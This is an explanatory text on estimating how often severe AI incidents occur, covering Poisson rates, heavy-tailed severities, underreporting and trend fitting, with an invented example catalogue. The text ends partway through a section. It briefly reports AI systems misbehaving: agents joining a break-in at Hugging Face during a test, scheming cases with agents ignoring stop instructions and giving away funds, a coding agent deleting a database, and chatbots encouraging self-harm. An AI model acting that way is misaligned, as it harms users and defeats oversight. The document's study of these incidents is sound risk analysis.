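# Estimating how often severe AI incidents will happen from a record that keeps changing

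## The quantity being estimated and the ideas it rests on

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or plays a material part in it. For example, an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy and a court makes the airline honour it, or a coding agent deletes a company's production database. Public databases and insurers' claims files now hold many such events, though few caused enormous harm. Estimating how often severe AI incidents will happen means using this record to fit a probability model of how often incidents occur and how bad they are, then calculating from the model how often a very bad one would be expected to occur, possibly one worse than any so far. Insurers have long done this for storms and earthquakes. It is more complicated for AI because the systems, how much people use them, and how people report their failures all change while the record accumulates.

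The quantity to estimate is a *tail frequency*, the expected number of incidents per year whose severity exceeds a stated high level. *Severity* is the size of an incident's harm on a stated scale, such as dollars lost or people killed. The expected number is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same year, so unlike a probability, it can be larger than one. "The rate of catastrophic AI incidents" is undefined until both a scale and a level are stated.

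Somebody has to choose the level. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) offers one ready-made: its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. (The definition covers only certain kinds of conduct by very large models, so it is an anchor for the number and not a general definition of a bad AI incident.)

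### Who needs it

Insurers need tail frequencies to set premiums. Suppose a policy pays its full limit of $50 million whenever a loss exceeds some level. If the tail frequency above that level is 0.02 a year, the insurer should expect to pay an average of $1 million a year before costs; if it is 0.04, $2 million. The limit is realistic, since Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* gives $50 million as the ceiling on the reinsurer Munich Re's cover for errors by AI models. The premium also depends on how much losses vary. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that two risks can have the same expected loss, but the more variable one requires the insurer to hold a much larger capital buffer, which makes the cover more expensive.

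Insurance claims are so far a poor guide to how often severe AI incidents will happen. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the insurer Allianz Commercial is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but current claims data would not put AI among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. Yet AI rose from tenth place to second in the company's 2026 Risk Barometer.

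Regulators in older industries write their limits as frequencies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

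AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which extra safeguards begin. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and include no estimate of likelihood. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" (help that an AI system gives to someone building a biological weapon) lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified severity times a quantified probability. That developer's framework mentioned thousands of deaths or injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attached no probability to any specific risk. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer may report either a range of probabilities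 against a range of damage in euros or just the word "moderate".

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models the harm from malicious use as attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success. The product is an expected harm per year, which is a different quantity from a tail frequency. A hundred $1 million losses every year and one $1 billion loss every ten years both average $100 million a year, but the frequency of losses above $500 million is zero in the first case and 0.1 per year in the second.

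### From a rate to a probability

Very severe incidents are too rare to count directly, so analysts split the tail frequency into two factors. They pick a *threshold*, a severity low enough that a fair number of incidents exceed it, and write

> tail frequency above x = (events per year above the threshold) × (exceedance probability at x)

where the *exceedance probability* is the chance that an incident already above the threshold also exceeds the higher level x. The record usually has something to offer on the first factor. Most of the trouble is in the second.

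Suppose some class of AI failure produces 30 losses a year above $1 million, and 1 in 100 of those goes above $100 million:

> 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 losses a year above $100 million
>
> P(at least one in a year) = 1 − exp(−0.3) ≈ 26%

The second line assumes a *Poisson process*, a model in which events occur independently of one another at a given rate, which may vary with time. The exponential comes from dividing the year into many short intervals. With 365 days and a 0.3/365 chance of an event on each, the probability of no event all year is (1 − 0.3/365) multiplied by itself 365 times, or about 0.741. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−0.3), which is also about 0.741. So P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−expected number) for a period of any length. Over five years at this rate, the expected number of events is 1.5 and the probability of at least one is 78%. If the rate is instead 0.3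 this year and 0.5 next year, the expected number over the two years is 0.8 and the probability of at least one is 55%.

The assumption that losses are independent is doubtful, because Trout and colleagues report that three providers of underlying models account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect can hit thousands of businesses at once. If the 0.3 severe losses expected each year always arrived in threes, the expected number would stay the same, but there would be only 0.1 clusters a year. The chance of any severe loss in a year would drop from 26% to about 10%, but each cluster would bring three losses at once. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing AI services, finds too few historical losses from AI catastrophes to estimate how strong this dependence is, so it uses analogues such as cloud outages.

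One could also count the three losses as a single incident three times the size. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open problem how to count harm that one model spreads over many people or deployments. Both factors of the identity depend on which count is used.

### Change over time, and amount of use

A process is *stationary* if its probabilities stay the same over time, and *non-stationary* if they change. For example, the number of sixes in a hundred daily throws of a fair die is stationary, so a day's count from last year is as good a guide to tomorrow's count as yesterday's is. The *return period*, the average time between events above a given level, has a clear meaning only when the process is stationary. If such events occur at a constant rate of 0.3 a year, the return period is a little over three years.

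If the player adds another die every week, the number of sixes per day climbs, although each die is as fair as before. The *exposure* has grown, meaning the amount of use during which an incident could happen, such as dice thrown, miles driven or tasks run. The *harm rate*, the number of true incidents per unit of exposure, is still one in six. If the player swapped in loaded dice instead, the harm rate would change and the exposure would not. Someone who sees only the count of sixes can't tell which of the two changed. The aviation limit above is a harm rate, and multiplying it by the hours flown in a year gives a yearly frequency. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year at exactly one failure per billion hours should expect 0.05 failures a year.

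For AI, both usage and the rate of incidents per use seem to be changing fast. In Trout and colleagues' data, an index of incidents with frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, or 4.5-fold. So although total incidents rose, incidents per unit of use fell to about 0.44 of their starting level after one year and 0.2 after two, which is the decline of roughly 80% that they report. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

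Those are recorded incidents, and their number can grow even if the number of actual incidents doesn't. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarizes a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who found growth of 29.7% to 62.2% a year across four databases of AI incidents and litigation. He cautions that the figures reflect reporting patterns, wider adoption and changes in what the databases cover, as well as the underlying risk.

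Severity can also change over time. Trout and colleagues compare an invented refund policy in 2022 with a 2025 lawsuit in which a solar company blames fabricated claims in Google's AI search for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. These cases are hand-picked, so they are weak evidence of a trend. But if severity is rising, the exceedance probability is rising along with the number of events, and a model that treats past severities as typical will produce estimates that are too low.

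### Heavy tails, fitting and simulation

A severity distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of a harm falls slowly as its size increases. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes such distributions as ones in which rare extreme events dominate the total risk. If 1,000 losses consist of 900 of $1 million, 90 of $10 million, 9 of $100 million and one of $1 billion, the largest makes up 27% of the total. Someone who had seen only the other 999 would calculate an average loss of about $2.7 million instead of $3.7 million. Human heights don't have a heavy tail, since no one person can much change the average of a thousand.

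*Fitting* a model means choosing its numbers so that it matches the record as closely as possible. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses, the best fit is a 70% chance of heads. For events over time, the simplest fit is the number of events divided by the number of years. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on frontier AI risk, estimates the frequency of catastrophes this way. Its model deliberately assumes there is no slow change in the risk. For severities above a threshold, the usual choice is a family of curves called the generalized Pareto distribution.

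*Monte Carlo simulation* means drawing many random histories from a model and counting how often an outcome occurs. To estimate the chance that two dice total 12, a computer can simulate 10,000 throws and count the 12s. It will find about 278, since the exact chance is 1 in 36. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) uses this method to estimate a company's yearly loss when its ranking algorithm goes wrong after an attacker tampers with its data. The inputs are ranges, such as $1,000 to $8,000 for lost productivity, with $4,000 most likely. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the expected yearly loss is $55,884, with a tenth of outcomes below $30,743 and a tenth above $87,879.

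### Three ways to be wrong

Those dollar figures look far more exact than they are, for three separate reasons.

*Simulation error* comes from drawing a finite number of histories. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Infectious Disease Mechanistic Models* (2021) calls it the simplest source of uncertainty to quantify and reduce. If the true probability is p and the computer draws M independent histories, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/M). For a 1% probability and 1,000 histories, that is 0.3 percentage points, nearly a third of the probability itself. Drawing 100,000 histories reduces it to 0.03 points, and drawing more can make it negligible.

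*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the model's fitted numbers that arises because the record is short. Ten incidents in a year fit a rate of 10 per year, but a true rate of 6 would produce ten or more in about one year in twelve, and a true rate of 16 would produce ten or fewer almost as often. Running more simulations does not reduce this uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* (2020) calls it input uncertainty and states that a complete account must include both it and simulation error. The paper also notes that robust methods already handle simulation error for many practical problems.

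*Model error* remains because the model's form or assumptions are wrong, and for rare events it can be much larger than the other two. Suppose the record shows that a tenth of the losses above $1 million exceed $10 million. If the probability falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in size, 1 in 100 of those losses exceeds $100 million. If it falls by the same factor with every additional $9 million (an exponential curve), only 1 in 100 billion does. Both curves match the recorded one-tenth exactly. Analysts can hedge by averaging over several forms, as *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) discusses, but the average covers only the forms they include.

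This list leaves out chance. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) separates uncertainty about the inputs from the randomness inherent in the system. That randomness would remain even if the model were perfect, so a forecaster who correctly gives a loss a 26% probability still doesn't know whether it will happen.

### The example catalogue

One small data set will carry the calculations from here on. **It is invented.** It lists AI-related losses above $10 million over five successive years:

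| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses above $10 million | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 53 |

None of the 53 reached $1 billion. How likely is at least one loss above $1 billion next year, and over the next five years?

The threshold is $10 million and the level x is $1 billion. Direct counting gives poor estimates of both factors. Dividing 53 events by 5 years gives 10.6 a year, about half the number in year 5. None of the 53 losses exceeded $1 billion, so direct counting would put the tail frequency at zero. That estimate is not credible, because even if 1 in 100 losses above the threshold exceeded $1 billion, a run of 53 would contain none of them 59% of the time.

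The analyst first decides what counts as a loss and estimates how many losses are missing from the record. The next steps are to fit a rate that can change from year to year, fit a curve to the severities above the threshold, combine the two by simulation and project the result over five years. Tests of AI systems can supply some evidence about failures that the record doesn't contain. The analyst then sets out the assumptions under which any of the answers has a guarantee, and backtests the model by fitting it to the first years of the catalogue and comparing its forecasts with the later years.

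## Assembling the record of AI incidents

The public record of AI incidents consists mostly of news stories that people or software have turned into database entries. Two of the best-known collections use different methods to create entries, and their totals are far apart.

The AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit, and human editors decide which to include. It accepts alleged harms and near-harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents there in about May 2026. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. Most of these contributors seem to submit articles they happen to read, so the count depends partly on what they read. Stanford University's *AI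 Index 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a largely automatic monitor of AI incidents. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard (something that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It added 435 entries in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for the whole of 2025. Some of the gap comes from duplicates and from general articles about a type of harm. The software processes the news four days at a time, so a follow-up article published a week later can become a second incident.

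Neither total measures how severe the incidents were. Researchers have used a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by the causes and types of risk in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but rating severity is harder. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, applied an existing severity rating to 75 self-driving incidents, of which 33 came out as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, even though fatal crashes involving Tesla and Uber cars had happened in the same years. The rating reflected an analyst's view of the implications for national security, not physical harm. An analyst can't fit a severity curve to grades like these, because they don't correspond to dollars or deaths.

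### One count, three factors

The number of entries in a year is a product:

> recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × probability of being recorded

Suppose people run a million tasks on some AI system in year 1, one task in 10,000 causes an incident, and a tenth of the incidents reach a database. The database then shows 10 incidents. In year 2 it shows 20. Here are three ways that could happen:

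| | Tasks run | Incidents per 10,000 tasks | Probability of being recorded | True incidents | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Year 2, if use doubled | 2,000,000 | 1 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Year 2, if the harm rate doubled | 1,000,000 | 2 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Year 2, if reporting doubled | 1,000,000 | 1 | 20% | 100 | 20 |

The count of 20 fits all of them equally well, as well as four times the use at half the harm rate and any other combination whose product is 20. More years of counts don't help, because each year adds three unknowns. At least one factor has to be determined using evidence from outside the database.

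Mengesha and colleagues tried this for one kind of harm, in which a US user seeks support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the act or fails to discourage it. They combined usage data with OpenAI's published figures on how its models respond. They estimate that users sought such support in about 4 million conversations in 2024, and that the chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them. For 2025, the estimates are about 12 million and 4 million. The estimated harm rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%, while the number of harmful conversations rose 1.7-fold.

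The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. If both the database and the estimate are right, the probability of a case being recorded must have risen about 3.6-fold. But half of the twelve entries were safety tests or articles about general patterns. Counting only individual cases, entries rose from two to six, and the probability of being recorded need only have risen 1.8-fold. These numbers are rough because there were only two cases in the first year and the estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use was growing while the harm rate fell or held steady, and about 10% that the harm rate was rising. They assign most of the remaining probability to the data being too uncertain to tell. Still, the rise in database entries probably doesn't mean that chatbots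 became several times more dangerous.

### How incidents drop out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an incident and a database entry. Suppose a company's coding agent corrupts customer records. Someone has to notice the damage (detection) and realise that the agent caused it (attribution). Someone has to write it down, and the note has to survive (recording). It has to reach someone willing to make it public (disclosure). The database has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

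Losses compound across the six filters. If 80% of incidents pass each filter, about 26% (0.8⁶) reach the database, and if 90% pass each one, about 53% do. Raising the pass rate from 80% to 90% at every stage would therefore roughly double the recorded count, even if the AI systems and their use did not change.

Some incidents enter the record much more easily than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American customer goes viral, the company apologises, and several newspapers cover it. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never be covered in the press, and the lender may replace it before anyone sees the pattern. Failures inside companies often go undisclosed because, as Trout and colleagues point out, businesses have reputational reasons to keep them quiet.

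How much missing incidents distort a tail frequency depends heavily on whether they are small or large. Suppose 100 losses above $10 million happen in a year, and five of them exceed $100 million. A database catches all five of the largest but only half of the other 95, so it lists about 52. The count of losses above $10 million is then about half what it should be, and the estimated probability that such a loss exceeds $100 million is about 10% instead of 5%. The two errors cancel when the count is multiplied by the probability, which still gives the correct frequency of five losses above $100 million a year.

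That doesn't carry over to $1 billion. To reach $1 billion, the analyst has to extend a curve fitted to the recorded losses, and large losses are overrepresented in the record, so the curve will tend to fall too slowly and the estimate will be too high. Raising the threshold to $100 million would remove the bias but leave only five losses to fit. If companies hide their largest losses, the bias goes the other way.

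### Late entries

Incidents also enter databases late, so the latest months seem to have had fewer incidents than they did. In the self-driving data of Abraham and colleagues, the average delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. For deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day, but the average was 17 days because a few cases took much longer to surface.

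The total for a year can change even after the year ends. The AI Incident Database listed 346 incidents for 2025 in January 2026 and 362 later. Late entries are the most likely reason for the increase of 16, although editors could also have changed some dates or split some entries.

The usual correction is *nowcasting*, dividing a recent count by the share of incidents normally recorded by that point. In the invented example catalogue, year 5 has 20 losses. If past years suggest that only 80% of losses are in the record this soon after the year ends, the corrected count is 20 / 0.8 = 25. Growth from year 4 then becomes 79% instead of 43%, which makes a big difference to any projection. The correction works only if reporting delays stay the same, and it is least reliable for the newest data. Abraham and colleagues allowed it to multiply the latest month's count of deepfake incidents by up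 to five.

An analyst also has to choose whether to date incidents by when they happened or by when they were reported. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents trended upward over the decade when counted by the date they happened, but downward when counted by the date of the reports.

### What counts as one incident

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD monitor for chatbot cases involving self-harm. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, one entry can cover many harms. Its twelve matching entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries about general patterns.

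Reasonable counts of the same attack can differ widely. According to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 AI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running in July 2026. Counting each agent separately would give about 700 incidents, nearly twice the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. The break-in could also be counted as one incident, because it was a single attack on one company and the agents exchanged messages throughout.

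Counting it as one incident and adding up all the harm makes more sense for estimating a tail frequency. The agents' actions plainly weren't independent, so 700 separate events would not fit a Poisson process. The choice is less obvious when a defect in one model harms thousands of unconnected businesses over several months. Insurers face the same problem when they write aggregation clauses, which define when losses count as one event, and Trout and colleagues recommend that policies covering AI specify what has to link the losses. The analyst has to apply the same rule to the whole record and to both factors of the tail frequency. Counting by victim for the rate and by attack for the severity would count the same harm many times over.

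### A test on self-driving cars

California makes it possible to check a news-based database against something better. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on its public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report their total autonomous miles each year, and they face penalties if they don't comply. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span only 74.)

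The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting doesn't seem to be the main reason for the weak correlation. Shifting one series by two months gave the highest correlation, but it was only 0.199, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant result.

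They then used a set of rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the collision reports. The two sortings agreed in 15.3% of months, against the 9.7% they would expect by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

> κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

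A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so 0.062 is close to nothing.

The test is somewhat harsher than it looks because the database and the collision reports could not agree in 54% of months. The database had no incidents in those months, which put them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", and the collision reports never fell into that phase. The two sources agreed in about a third of the remaining 39 months. The database's incidents also come from several jurisdictions and include a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and a complaint about how Tesla described its driver-assistance software. I'd expect a weak correlation between such a list and Californian collisions even if the database were complete.

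The suspension of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company, is a clearer example of what the database misses. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road, and the company stopped operating. In the state's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. The rise could easily be chance, but the database shows no sign of the drop.

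From December 2020 to November 2024, the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database gained 39 self-driving incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly count was flat over those four years, while the number of incidents per million miles fell by about 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents come from growing use rather than growing danger. The evidence is weak because the p-value is 0.274, meaning that a trend at least this strong would turn up more than a quarter of the time if the true rate were constant. The mileage also covers only California, while the incident count includes other places.

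Abraham and colleagues think experts can do better than the phase rules by reading the reports. Using only the database, they identified Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023 as moments when the amount of driving changed sharply. That is plausible, but it wasn't a blind test because they already had the collision data.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Incidents are also more likely to be recorded if someone looks for the ones that newspapers ignore. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searches social media for cases of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its user or developer didn't intend. It also collects cases of related behaviour, such as an agent ignoring an instruction to stop.

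For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI and a problem and included a screenshot or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed the obviously irrelevant posts and left 183,420. A stronger model scored the quality of the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents for the five months from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

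On a sample of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents, or 74%, scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts, so a cut-off of 6 would have left only 182. Most of the harm was minor or reversible. Among the worse cases, one agent gave away about $270,000 in cryptocurrency, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that cases like these may have been plain errors rather than scheming.

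The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. People posting more about AI going wrong therefore doesn't explain the whole increase, because incidents should then have risen about as fast as the other posts did.

It doesn't account for exposure, meaning how much people used agents. Several companies released new agents during those months, and nobody outside them knows how many tasks the agents ran. It also doesn't rule out a change in what people post. If users became more likely to attach a full transcript, more posts would score 5 or above even if the number of complaints stayed the same. For example, a tripling of agent use and a 1.6-fold rise in the share of posts that are well documented would produce almost the entire increase,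 with no change in the harm rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or different reporting could explain the rise.

### Incidents per unit of use

Most AI systems have no equivalent of mileage, so researchers have to build an indirect measure of use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that eight deepfake tools had received on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. They also adjusted for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake". The raw count of incidents rose sharply in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped earlier, in March 2022. The raw count was highest between February and September 2025, at 13.2 incidents a month, while the adjusted series was close to its long-run average because the tools had become much more popular. But stars measure interest in a tool, and people can make any number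 of deepfakes with a single popular tool. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had fallen or the measure of use had just grown faster than the incidents.

Trout and colleagues report that incidents per unit of use fell 80% for frontier AI, but this figure depends on how they measured use and incidents. Their usage index combines user numbers for Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the total amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which gets double weight. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two series based on OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures about harmful content and banned accounts.

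To check whether one unusual series explained the fall in the ratio of incidents to use, Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series in turn. The 2025 ratio was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, compared with 19.6% when every series was included. They then left out two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception measured incidents using only the companies' disclosures, which have hardly any data for 2023.

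This makes it very likely that measured use grew faster than measured incidents, but it is weaker evidence about the harm rate. Dividing by use removes only one of the three factors, leaving the harm rate multiplied by the probability that an incident is recorded. The ratio could fall by 80% because AI became five times safer per use, or because incidents became five times less likely to be recorded. If the harm rate and the recording probability fell by the same proportion, each would now be at about 44% of its 2023 level.

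Trout and colleagues list reporting biases in both directions. More public interest in AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy and so less likely to be reported. They suspect that the growing under-reporting is much the stronger bias. If they're right, the harm rate has fallen by less than their ratio suggests.

Company disclosures also show more violations when a company spends more on detection, and they include misuse that the company stopped before it did any harm. Trout and colleagues argue that counting this stopped misuse inflates the incident index and so makes their conclusion cautious. But the index is set to 1 in 2023, so stopped misuse inflates later values only if its share of incidents has grown since then.

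The amount of text AI models process grows faster than the number of things people do with AI, because newer models process far more text for each answer. The choice of measure greatly affects the apparent trend. Entries in the AI Incident Database per dollar of business spending fell by 91% in two years, while OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

### What mandatory reporting supplies

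California's self-driving rules provide a nearly complete count of collisions by test vehicles, along with the exposure. Abraham and colleagues know of no other area of AI where both are available. The data cover only one kind of event in one state, so they are of little use for estimating other harms, such as financial losses from coding agents.

The EU's AI Act is much broader. Article 73 requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and Article 55 requires them from the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. These requirements have added little to the public record so far. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Mengesha and colleagues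 note that even when the reports arrive, the authorities are not required to combine or publish them. They add that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require only a handful of frontier developers to report incidents. The laws cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, which are the most important events for estimating how often severe incidents will happen. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires the reports to be public, and as of May 2026 no other jurisdiction had a reporting duty specific to AI.

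New reporting duties also make trends harder to study. If a law raises the probability that an incident is recorded from 20% to 90%, the count jumps 4.5-fold in the year the law takes effect, even if incidents are no more frequent. An analyst who knows the date can treat the years before and after separately, though that leaves even fewer years of data for each fit.

### What may be missing from the example catalogue

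In the example catalogue, losses above $10 million rose from 4 in year 1 to 20 in year 5. If use grew by 50% a year, that would explain the whole increase, since 1.5⁴ is about 5. The catalogue should then record about 30 losses in year 6 if the other factors stay the same. Alternatively, there may have been 27 losses every year, with the share that reached the catalogue rising from 15% to 75%. In that case, we should expect at most 27 in year 6, even if the catalogue records every loss. A forecaster who fits a growth curve to the counts alone is in effect assuming that whatever caused the increase will continue.

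A second list can help estimate how many losses are missing. Suppose an insurer's claims files contain 30 AI-related losses above $10 million from the same five years, and 20 of them are also in the catalogue. The catalogue then includes two-thirds of the insurer's losses. If it also includes two-thirds of all such losses, the true total is the catalogue's 53 divided by ⅔, or about 80. Epidemiologists call this method *capture–recapture* and use it to estimate how many cases of a disease went unreported.

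The method assumes that a loss in one list is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Two databases built from news stories strongly violate that assumption, because both will include widely covered incidents and miss those that got no coverage. The overlap is then too large, which makes the estimate of missing losses too small. Insurance claims files are a better second list, since a company can file a claim without any journalist hearing about it.

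Without a second list, the analyst can use the 53 recorded losses to estimate only the rate of recorded losses. If the catalogue included two-thirds of losses at every size, the true frequency of losses above $1 billion would be 1.5 times the fitted model's estimate.

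## Fitting a rate that changes over time

The example catalogue has 4, 6, 9, 14 and 20 losses above $10 million in its five years. To estimate a tail frequency for year 6, the analyst must first estimate how many losses above $10 million to expect that year. These counts can give anything from 11 to 30, depending on how the analyst assumes the rate changes. These estimates are of recorded losses, so they include the effect of any change in reporting.

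### A constant rate

In the simplest model, every year's count comes from a Poisson distribution with the same mean λ:

> P(k events in a year) = exp(−λ) × λᵏ / k!
>
> estimate of λ = 53 events / 5 years = 10.6 a year

The relative standard error of a rate based on N events is 1/√N, which is 14% for 53 events.

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates reports reaching an AI regulator independently and at constant rates of 25 a month from the public, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and 5 from experts. Constant rates are good enough for the paper's purpose, which is to compare ways of deciding which reports to handle first, but they would be a poor way to forecast the number of reports in 2030.

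A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so a much larger variance suggests that the model fits poorly. The catalogue's five counts have a variance of 41.8, which is 3.9 times their mean. If the rate were constant, a ratio that high would occur in about one in 300 catalogues. The counts also rise every year, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The analyst can therefore safely reject a constant rate.

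### A trend, with exposure as an offset

The next simplest model multiplies the expected count by the same factor every year:

> log μₜ = a + b × t

Here μₜ is the expected count in year t, and each year's expected count is exp(b) times the previous year's. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the a and b that make the recorded counts most probable. For the catalogue, b is 0.403, so the expected count grows by about 50% a year and is about 30 in year 6.

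The 95% interval for the growth rate is 21% to 85% a year, and the interval for the year 6 mean is roughly 18 to 52. The actual count would also vary by chance around that mean, so its interval is wider, at about 15 to 56. Both year 6 intervals assume the growth continues for another year.

The fitted curve passes within half an event of all five counts. This fit is unrealistically close because the catalogue is invented. With a true mean of 20, a real count would typically differ from it by four or five events.

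If the analyst knows the exposure, it can go into the model as an *offset*:

> log μₜ = log(exposureₜ) + a + b × t

The offset has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that doubling use doubles the expected number of events. The slope b then measures the change over time in recorded events per unit of use. If use grew by 50% a year, b is almost exactly zero, and the analyst might drop it. The forecast for year 6 is still about 30 if use grows by another 50%, but the interval for the mean narrows to between 23 and 40. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the rate per unit of use will stay constant. If use grows by only 20% in year 6, the forecast falls to 24, whereas the model without exposure still gives 30.

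If events per unit of use keep drifting as use grows, the offset may be wrong. The analyst can also estimate a coefficient for log exposure and check whether it is far from 1. Both checks need exposure data, which rarely go back far for AI. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-linear trend to 128 months of self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated by when they happened. The trend implies growth of about 12% a year, with a 95% interval of 3% to 22%. They had mileage for only 48 of those months, so the growth may just reflect more driving.

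A single trend also assumes that every kind of incident grows at the same rate. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some grew as a share of the coverage, some shrank, and others came and went. Combining such themes can make the total grow at an increasing rate. If one kind of incident stays at 10 a year while another goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the total goes 11, 12, 14, 18, 26. The total's yearly growth rises from 9% to 44%, even though each kind's growth rate is constant. A log-linear fit to that total would forecast too few incidents.

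### More scatter than a Poisson model allows

Counts often vary around their trend by more than a Poisson model allows. The *negative binomial* model handles this by letting the underlying rate vary at random from one period to the next:

> variance = μ + α × μ²

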